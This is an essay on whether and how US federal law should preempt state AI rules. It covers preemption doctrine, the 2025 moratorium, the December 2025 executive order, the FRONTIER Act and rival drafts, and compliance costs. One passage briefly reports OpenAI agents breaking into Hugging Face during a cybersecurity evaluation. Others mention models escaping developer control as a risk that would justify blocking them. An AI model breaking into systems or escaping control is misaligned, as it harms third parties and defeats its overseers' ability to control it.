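# Does Preempting Local AI Rules Trade Safety Learning for Uniformity?

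## What preemption is and what the trade is said to be

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. In the United States it usually means that an act of Congress overrides state and local laws on some subject. Artificial intelligence became such a subject because the states legislated first. Riggs, in the constitutional essay *Moratoria After Murphy*, cites Illinois's ban on the use of AI in therapy and California's requirement that large AI developers disclose their safety policies. Firms that sell one product across the country would rather meet one set of rules, and they have allies in Washington. Jung (2026) quotes President Trump's demand of November 2025 for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes. Critics answer that a single standard would deprive the country of the chance to find out which rules work, and would silence the officials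 who tend to notice harms first. How far the critics are right depends a good deal on the legal form of the preemption.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts preemption into a few types.

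In express preemption, Congress displaces state law through explicit wording in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enact or enforce laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The Supreme Court later relied on those words to stop a state from policing how airlines advertised their fares.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. If federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, and federal law would override the state's rule. Courts also set aside state laws that a firm could obey alongside federal law but that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

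Field preemption goes furthest. When federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left the states no room to regulate, even state laws that agree with federal law are invalid. Nuclear safety is such a field, but states can still regulate nuclear power for other reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's concern was economic and not about radiation.

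Conflict and field preemption both depend on what judges infer about Congress's purpose. A statute with an express preemption clause can still preempt more by implication, so a bill's clause doesn't always show everything the bill would preempt.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

The difference between floor preemption, ceiling preemption and a moratorium matters more for learning. Floor preemption sets a minimum, so states may be stricter than federal law but not weaker. Ceiling preemption also sets a maximum, so states may not be stricter on the subject covered. A moratorium bars state rules for a fixed time without replacing them with a federal rule.

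Suppose a hypothetical rule required AI developers to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours. Under a federal floor or ceiling, Congress would enact that requirement itself. A moratorium would create no federal reporting requirement, and states that already had the rule would have to stop enforcing it.

| | May a state demand a report within 24 hours? | May a state enforce its own copy of the 72-hour rule? | Who must report in a state with no rule? |
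|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Yes | Yes | Every developer |
| Ceiling | No | Depends on the wording | Every developer |
| Moratorium | Not until it expires | Not until it expires | No one |

A laxer state rule, such as one that gives developers a week to report, changes nothing under the floor or the ceiling, because developers must still file the federal report by the third day. The uncertain entry in the table reflects the wording of several federal statutes, which forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has read two of these statutes to allow identical state duties, even where the state lets injured people sue for damages and federal law does not. A state with an identical rule can enforce it when the federal agency is slow to act.

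What anyone could find out also differs. With a floor, officials could compare the states that chose 24 hours with those that stayed at 72. A ceiling ends that comparison but still produces a national file of incidents. A moratorium produces neither, unless firms report of their own accord. (A bill that pairs real federal rules with a bar on state law lasting a few years is a ceiling with a sunset, or expiry date, although people often call it a moratorium.)

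Statutes do not always make clear whether they set a floor or a ceiling. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued that a carmaker was negligent for not installing a driver's airbag. Federal safety standards looked like minimums, but the Supreme Court blocked the claim because it found that regulators had wanted manufacturers to choose among a mix of restraints. Eleven years later, the Court let a similar claim about rear seatbelts proceed because giving manufacturers a choice was not a significant objective of that regulation. Carmakers and states had to wait through years of litigation to learn which kind of standard they had.

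### The words that set the reach

An express preemption clause has to describe the state laws it displaces, and a small change in wording can greatly change which laws those are. "Related to" and "relating to" are among the broadest phrases. Courts read them to cover any state law with a "connection with" the federal subject or a "reference to" it. One state's law protecting employee benefit plans from debt collectors was preempted because its text mentioned the plans, even though the law was meant to support the federal pension statute. Justice Scalia remarked that "everything is related to everything else," and the Court does exclude state laws whose effects on the federal subject are "tenuous, remote, or peripheral."

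The phrase "expressly regulates", used in the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, is at the narrow end. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a facial test, under which a state law is preempted only if it names the forbidden subject on its face and regulates it. The phrase "specifically regulating", from a 2026 discussion draft for a federal AI statute, is somewhere between the narrow and broad ends. No existing preemption law uses it. Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test, which looks at what a state law does rather than what it mentions. The precedent is a case about California's ban on selling certain pork. California had no power to tell slaughterhouses how to operate, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not avoid that limit through a sales ban that "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

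Suppose a state requires hospitals to report harmful errors by diagnostic software within 24 hours. The rule's text never mentions AI, but nearly all such software uses it. A federal law preempting state laws "relating to" AI would probably override the rule, while one preempting laws that "expressly regulate" AI would leave it in place. If the federal law said "specifically regulating", the outcome would depend on whether the judge looked at the rule's text or its effect, and a cautious legislature may not pass the rule at all.

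Some preemption clauses leave states more room. The federal railway safety statute, for example, lets states regulate a subject until there is a federal rule "covering" it, and courts ask whether the federal rule substantially subsumes that subject. States can therefore regulate first and lose authority only one topic at a time.

Supporters of the moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 suggested that doubts about its scope would be resolved in the states' favour. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* cited the presumption against preemption, under which courts do not displace traditional state powers unless Congress clearly meant to. But the presumption gives the states little assurance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has applied it inconsistently, and suggested in 2016 that it does not apply when a statute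 contains an express preemption clause. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question since then have agreed.

### What survives

Many preempting statutes include a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that stay in force. Some of these clauses make the federal statute a minimum standard that states can exceed. For example, the federal law on electronic payments displaces only inconsistent state laws, and a state law is not inconsistent if it gives consumers more protection. The Supreme Court has twice read clauses that save "State" law as also protecting local ordinances, once on pesticides and once on tow trucks, because it regards local governments as agencies through which a state exercises its powers.

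A federal statute can preempt state-law claims even if it has a savings clause. The car safety statute in *Geier* had one that preserved liability under common law (the judge-made law behind most injury suits). The Court agreed that the clause kept the express preemption provision from barring the airbag claim, but still held the claim preempted as an obstacle to federal policy.

Most of the AI bills include a savings clause that preserves "generally applicable" laws. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) describes these as laws that apply to AI only incidentally, in the same way as to other technologies. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* includes laws on deceptive business practices, civil rights and product recalls. Such laws tend to survive even without a savings clause. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let state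 antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines proceed, even though federal law otherwise occupied the field, because the antitrust law was not "aimed" at gas companies and applied to all businesses alike. If generally applicable laws did not survive, a firm could escape fraud law by using a chatbot to commit the fraud.

So even under a broad AI ceiling, a state attorney general could probably still sue a developer for deceiving its customers, and the lawsuit would bring facts to light. But the state could not impose a 72-hour reporting duty for AI, because that rule would deliberately single out the technology. The line between general laws and AI-specific ones is blurry. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 was prompted by AI but prohibits copying a performer's voice by any technological means, and LawAI, Bullock's institute, concludes that no one can say how a court would classify it. Drafters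 can also limit the exemption for general laws. A 2025 amendment to the moratorium exempted such laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a condition that LawAI thought would probably defeat the exemption and lead to a lot of litigation.

### The limit in *Murphy v. NCAA*

Congress may override state law, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court drew that line most sharply in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting. A 1992 federal law barred most states from authorizing sports gambling but did not make the gambling itself a federal offence. In 2014, New Jersey partly repealed its ban so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. The Court struck down the federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains that Congress can preempt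 state law only by regulating private actors.

Read literally, that would invalidate many federal preemption clauses, including the one in the Airline Deregulation Act, which also tells states what they may not enact. The Court replied that the test is whether a provision, fairly read, imposes a duty on private parties or gives them a right, however it is phrased. The airline statute gives carriers a federal right to set fares free of state control.

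A federal 72-hour rule with a ceiling passes this test easily, because it regulates developers. A moratorium is a harder case, and lawyers disagree about it. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, take the Court to mean that Congress may not bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme governing the private actors there. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* doubts that even a short and narrow moratorium is clearly lawful. Riggs thinks a moratorium without federal rules would be bad policy but argues that it would be constitutional. Rights can exist without a regulatory scheme, as freedom of speech does. And if Congress repealed the duties in a valid labelling law but kept its preemption clause, it is hard to see how the repeal would turn that clause into an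 order to the states.

A subtler objection applies to moratoriums that block only new laws. If California had already banned students from using AI to write essays and Montana had not, Californians would lack a freedom that Montanans had, so it is unclear what federal right the moratorium creates. Riggs answers that it creates a right not to be subject to a certain kind of state law passed after a certain date. The objection does not apply to the 2025 House text, which barred states from enforcing both existing and new AI laws.

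Riggs has the stronger argument on the wording of *Murphy*, which allows a law that merely confers rights. But the airline statute left federal constraints on the carriers in place, and the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on a bar on state regulation that is as broad as the AI moratorium and has as little federal regulation alongside it. Such a law would probably be challenged in court as soon as it passed, and states would be unsure in the meantime whether they could enforce their own rules.

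### The European counterpart

The European Union's equivalent of preemption is harmonisation, which replaces differing national rules with common ones. Minimum harmonisation sets a floor, so the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lets member states protect their consumers more strictly. Stricter national rules are not allowed under maximum harmonisation, which sets a ceiling, as in the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. A directive sets a result that each country must write into its own law, whereas a regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, applies directly. EU law has no rule like the one in *Murphy*, since directives routinely require national legislatures to act. But the treaty lets a country seek the European Commission's approval for a stricter national rule on a few grounds, including environmental protection.

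### The claim in four parts

Arguments about preemption are much older than AI. Supporters cited by the Congressional Research Service value uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents value experimentation, governments closer to the voter, and state courts that compensate people whom federal rules overlook. Participants in the AI debate have reduced much of this to a trade in which the country gains a single market but learns less. That description is accurate only if four separate propositions are true.

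1. Differing rules are costly. A commentary in Lawfare warns that if every state goes its own way, the result will impede "the free flow of algorithmic commerce and speech". A count of state laws cannot establish this. Some rules differ only on paper, and a firm can often satisfy several by obeying the strictest. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that divergence alone has seldom justified preemption; the market must also be a truly national one, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice.

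2. Local rules generate knowledge. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the moratorium, calls state efforts critical because they allow for experimentation. Variety by itself teaches nothing, however. A rule has to be in force, and someone has to observe what it does. The proposition also covers early warning, where a local office hears of a harm before anyone in the capital has.

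3. Governments use that knowledge. Legislatures copy one another for many reasons, and evidence is only one of them. Bullock notes that the 2026 federal draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from a California statute. At that point the statute had been in effect for about five months, which is long enough to borrow a text and hardly long enough to know whether it works.

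4. Preemption stops it. This is plainest for a moratorium. A floor leaves stricter states free to experiment, and general state law goes on producing complaints and lawsuits under most ceilings. A federal agency that received every incident report in the country might even learn more than fifty states with partial files, provided that Congress created the duty to report and that the agency read what came in.

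## What the American AI proposals would stop states from doing

Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI rules, though Republicans have tried since spring 2025 and some Democrats have since joined them. The early proposals would have barred nearly all state rules aimed at AI without replacing them with federal rules. Later proposals would impose duties on companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and bar fewer state rules. The newest would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

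| Proposal | Bar on state rules | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-bill moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific rules, for ten years (later five) | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; federal lawsuits and funding conditions | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits |
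| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Much the same, plus emergency orders against models |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope under negotiation | A duty of care and a power to block models |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Some state AI laws | Outside evaluations and a narrow power to block models |
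| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None on stricter rules | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers |

### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax and spending bill of 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it would have broadly restricted states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems include software that scores tenants or ranks job applicants, so the moratorium would have covered much more than chatbots. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to use, along with general laws such as those on fraud. Developers would have had no new federal duties during those ten years.

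A critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the bill's definitions would treat software that generates content or recommends videos as an AI model. Social media companies could then have tuned their feeds to keep teenagers hooked without having to follow state child-protection laws. The exemption for general laws might have preserved some of those laws, but a design code written with recommendation algorithms in mind would have been hard to classify as a general law.

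Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority as long as its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws affects neither by itself (the same analysis called it "nothing but policy"), so the Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. That is a funding condition rather than preemption in the strict sense, though the effect might have been the same for a state where many households lacked broadband.

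Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years, but their compromise collapsed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once the deal had failed.

Republican leaders tried again that November, when President Trump was demanding a single federal standard. They hoped to add the measure to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress reliably passes, but gave up before any text came to a vote. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and suggested that the White House was working on a compromise that might leave the states some power over AI.

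On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can preempt state law, so the order puts pressure on states. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on the ground that those laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal law. It also directs the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws that the department considers onerous and to attach conditions to some of the remaining broadband money. The order puts no duties on AI developers, and every state law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state backs down.

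Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado "the test case". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state over its AI law, and the Justice Department took the company's side. Colorado has meanwhile replaced its law on algorithmic bias with requirements that Bullock describes as less onerous and more friendly to business. It is hard to tell how much federal pressure contributed to the change, because companies in Colorado disliked the original law from the start.

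House Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order. *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation to Repeal White House*, from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, describes the order as designed to establish a moratorium on state AI policies. In practice, the order is weaker than a moratorium, because a state can continue its AI policies if it is willing to go to court and risk losing the grant money.

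In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation, which did not itself change any law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework recommended preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" in favour of a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state authority. This test would be hard to apply, because people who disagree about a state rule usually disagree about whether its burden is undue. A draft from Blackburn, released the same day, added a federal programme at the Department of Energy to study frontier risks, including the loss of human control over AI systems and adversaries' use of AI as a weapon.

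### The Great American AI Act and the meaning of "development"

The first proposal to offer a substantial federal regime in exchange for preemption came in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had backed the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Bullock reports that Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattacks.

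The draft's safety duties would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computational operations. The larger ones would have to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. They would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and again every six months. All covered companies would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to a federal office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York and Illinois set the deadline at 72 hours, so except in emergencies, the federal rule would give companies longer to report than the state rules it displaced.

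The federal rules would be stronger in other respects. xAI satisfies California's transparency law with a framework that Bullock calls barebones, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what companies publish. Illinois requires audits, but the company picks and pays the auditor, and the statute gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules about who qualifies. A federal licensing office could write those rules. But Bullock points out that the draft leaves unclear what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

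Section 121 of the draft would bar states for three years from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". General laws would still be allowed, as would laws on "post-deployment activities", meaning how companies distribute, offer and use AI after releasing it. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model (adjusting it with further training), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

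The sponsors and their critics immediately disagreed about which state laws this covers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives the narrower reading, from Trahan's office. By that account, the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content. It would also "federalize" state frontier safety laws by moving their requirements into federal law. All other state laws would remain in force.

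Bullock thinks a court would go further and judge a state law by its effect, as courts have under federal statutes on energy efficiency, air pollution, meat inspection and trucking. He concludes that section 121 would probably preempt any law that works mainly by regulating development, and any law that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it develops its models.

On that test he lists several existing measures that the draft would almost certainly preempt, beyond the frontier safety laws:

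- Texas's AI statute, which among other things prohibits developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes
- AB 2013, the California law on training data
- the Colorado law that replaced the earlier one on algorithmic bias
- certain California privacy regulations on automated decisions

State laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, are harder to classify. They apply to the "operators" who offer a chatbot to the public, which seems to be a post-deployment activity, but complying might require retraining the model. Suppose a law forbids a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm. If the operator can comply by screening the chatbot's replies, the law regulates use and is not preempted. If screening misses too much and only retraining works, the operator must do something the draft counts as development,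 and the law may be preempted. The outcome could therefore depend on how well screening works at the time of the lawsuit. The draft's definition of development also stops at deployment, so it is unclear how it would treat a model that a company keeps retraining after release.

The text gives the sponsors some support, because "specifically" is a limiting word, and the Future of Privacy Forum agrees that the effect would probably be greatest for the frontier safety laws. But Bullock's reading looks more likely, partly because of what Trahan's office conceded. AB 2013 only requires developers to describe their training data, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. If that counts as specifically regulating development, it is hard to see how Texas's outright ban on developing certain systems would not. Bullock suggests the sponsors could settle this with a clarifying amendment, and thinks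 most of the draft's critics in AI safety would drop their opposition if the bar covered only subjects the federal rules address.

Other critics read section 121 even more broadly. MacKenzie says in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that civil rights enforcement and the protection of artists are at stake. The civil rights worry seems overstated for ordinary discrimination law, which applies to employers whatever tools they use. It has more force for AI-specific rules that require developers to test hiring models for bias before release.

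Bullock worries less about losing existing state laws than about losing those that states would otherwise have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029. California, New York and Illinois meant their frontier statutes as first steps, and he expects more ambitious ones to become politically possible as the risks grow. He thinks the draft contains the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He is also impatient with people who reject the whole approach, because he expects more improvised decisions like one the Commerce Department made that June if Congress does nothing. The department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

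### The FRONTIER Act's shorter list

After the sponsors spent seven weeks taking comments, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a rewritten bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the bill's preemption clause, section 9, as matched to the functions that the act itself takes over. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but it backed the new bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* attributes the group's shift to the narrower clause.

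Section 9 bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents to government. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors, their rules for buying AI themselves, and their power to regulate the businesses and people who use it, provided they put no obligations on developers concerning how they train, evaluate or release models.

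The federal duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report when it releases the model. Developers that have recently spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit of whether they follow it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

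The three barred areas all concern information, so states would clearly lose some means of finding out what developers are doing. Section 9 does not expressly stop a state from forbidding the release of a dangerous model or making its developer pay for the damage. Licensing is different, because the auditing clause covers any approval that a state makes a condition of release. A court might also strike down a state's ban as an obstacle to the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, much as the Supreme Court blocked the airbag claim in *Geier*.

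The bill partly makes up for this by letting state attorneys general opt in to the federal reporting system. Those who did would receive incident and audit reports, and so see much of what the federal government saw, but they could not ask for anything else. They could also sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the federal government sued a company over the same breaches of the verification rules, the state's case would have to wait. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, so outside researchers could not use it to obtain them.

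The bar on state rules matches the federal duties less closely for incident reports than for the rest. The clauses on disclosure and audits depend on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. The clause on incidents covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size. Suppose a state required the maker of hospital diagnostic software to report dangerous failures to the health department. The model would almost certainly be too small to trigger any federal duty, yet section 9 might still bar the rule. The state could argue for a narrower reading based on the clause's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", or avoid the problem by requiring the hospitals to report instead.

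The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean obligations that a state adopts after the act passes, in which case California's existing law would survive. Trahan's office plainly doesn't intend that reading, since its summary names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets. "New" could also mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, so a state might still be able to enforce its own copy of a federal duty.

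The June draft would have barred states from regulating a wide and uncertain area for three years. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers a much smaller area but has no expiry date, so the bar would last until Congress changed the law. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model by regulation but could not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another act to extend the federal duties to smaller models if they turned out to be dangerous.

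### Rival drafts and the turn to floors

The FRONTIER Act soon had competition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add provisions on containing models and was pressing for a committee to consider the bill in September, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

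In the Senate, Thune and Cruz were in talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. A duty of care is broader than a duty to publish or report, because a company that had filed every document could still be in breach. If the senators tied preemption to a duty of care, they would have grounds for displacing a wider range of state rules than section 9 does, so the wording of the preemption clause would matter even more than in the House bill.

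Anthropic, one of the companies these bills would regulate, had been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, periodically assess each company and its models, and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

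The draft would also preempt some state AI laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies that it had been promoting since June. However, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company conceded the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

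By November some members of Congress no longer thought that federal safety rules had to limit what states could require. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Beyer's office published. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Republican from Utah, welcomes the room it leaves for her state to set its own safeguards. The three were still collecting comments on the bill's text, and the exact wording will determine how much states can do. A court could still find that a particular state rule obstructs the federal scheme unless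 the statute guards against that.

### The position after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it, and the committees that consider it will have new chairs. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

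President Trump, who has asked for uniformity since 2025, can veto any bill Congress passes. A Democratic majority that wants a federal floor would need his signature or two-thirds of each house, so any bargain would probably include some kind of ceiling on state rules. In early December 2026, no federal statute had displaced the state AI laws as a group. The executive order remained in place, and companies still had to comply with the state rules that no court had blocked.

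## What differing rules cost and what uniformity saves

A company's costs under differing rules depend less on the number of laws than on whether it can obey them all with one product. Yet the usual evidence that differing rules are costly is a count of them. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from a trade group for technology companies, lists 1,134 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted. The group expects each state to add two or three laws a year, each conflicting with another state's.

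### Where the costs come from

A company that sells in several states first has to learn what each law requires. Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that the legal work for California's consumer privacy law would cost each company $50,000 to $1 million. They based this range on informal consultations, in a study that California's justice department commissioned before the law took effect.

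Differing rules also duplicate paperwork. Two states may require much the same report on different forms, so a company pays for some of the work twice. Regulators can reduce this cost without requiring less information. In 2025, for example, the California Privacy Protection Agency clarified that a business could reuse a risk assessment prepared under another state's law (*Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*).

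Redesign usually costs more than paperwork. If a state's rule changes how a product works, the company must change the product for everyone or build and test a separate version for that state and keep both up to date. Sometimes even a second version doesn't help. CCIA gives the example of an AI tool that employees in two states use together. If the states' requirements conflict, the developer may have to pull out of one.

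Suppose a company offers a chatbot nationwide. Ten states require a yearly summary of its safety testing, and their laws differ only in deadlines and formatting. The first summary costs $100,000, and each further state adds $5,000 for a lawyer's check and a reformatted copy. Another state requires the company to keep records of children's conversations for two years so investigators can consult them, while a twelfth requires it to delete them within 30 days. A system that satisfies one of these two rules costs $100,000. Obeying both costs another $500,000, because the company must work out which state each child is in and run two systems.

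| | First law | Added by the rest | Total | Saved by one national rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten similar disclosure laws | $100,000 | $45,000 | $145,000 | $45,000 |
| Two contradictory record-keeping laws | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | $500,000 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever reformatting a report is much cheaper than building a second system. The disclosure rules cost about a quarter as much as the record-keeping rules even though there are five times as many of them, so counting laws would misstate the burden. The last column is smaller than the total because the company must still pay to follow the national rule.

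Counting state laws can overstate how much they differ. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by January 2026. Crenshaw (2026), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wants a federal law but acknowledges that most of the twenty follow Virginia's model, with outliers such as California and Maryland. State laws on frontier models also closely resemble one another.

These costs hurt small companies most because many of the costs are fixed. A legal opinion costs about the same whether the client has ten thousand customers or ten million. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the state's newest privacy rules will cost a small business about $16,400 a year and a typical business about $20,400, although the typical business presumably earns far more. The Fortune article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping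 China* (2026) argues that large companies can manage the cost of fragmentation but startups cannot. Haykel's *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (2025) criticises the 2025 moratorium but agrees that preemption would spare startups high compliance costs.

Legislatures can protect small companies by exempting them. California's rules apply only above certain thresholds, one of which is $28 million in revenue, and the privacy agency expects them to cover about 52,000 California businesses. Few coffee shops would be covered, although Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, warn that the rules will make the owner of a local coffee shop think twice about using AI to expand into other states.

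### Following the strictest state

Unless state rules contradict one another, following the strictest everywhere is often cheaper than maintaining a separate version of a product for each state. AI developers have a particular reason to do this. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, points out that a lab trains a frontier model over several months and cannot train a separate one for each state. If a state's rule affects training, the developer must follow it everywhere or stop serving that state, and few would give up California. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that any comprehensive AI law in California will become the de facto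 national standard.

A state's rule on training would affect users in other states, but a rule on deployment might not, because a company can show a notice, switch off a feature or filter a chatbot's replies according to where the user is. For example, a company might change how its chatbot talks to children only in the state that requires it.

Supporters of uniformity often complain both that companies must build for fifty sets of rules and that the strictest state's rules govern everyone. These can't both be true of the same product feature. Crenshaw and Richards write that companies operating nationwide must in effect follow the most restrictive state laws. Such a company has one version of its product, so apart from legal fees and some paperwork, its complaint is that the rule is too strict. A federal rule as strict as California's would save it little. A laxer federal rule would save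 it more, but only because the rule is laxer.

### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimate comes from *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), by Castro, Dascoli and Diebold of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose donors include large technology companies. The paper projects that privacy laws in all fifty states would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses.

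Castro and colleagues counted how many of 15 privacy restrictions each state had adopted between 2003 and 2021. They added every other state's count to each state's own, weighted by the other state's share of the national market. They multiplied the result by each industry's reliance on data, measured by its software spending per worker, and compared this index with the industry's profits. A one-point rise in the index was associated with a 0.39% fall in profits. They then applied that relationship to a scenario in which 32 states have privacy laws by the fifth year and all 50 by the fifteenth.

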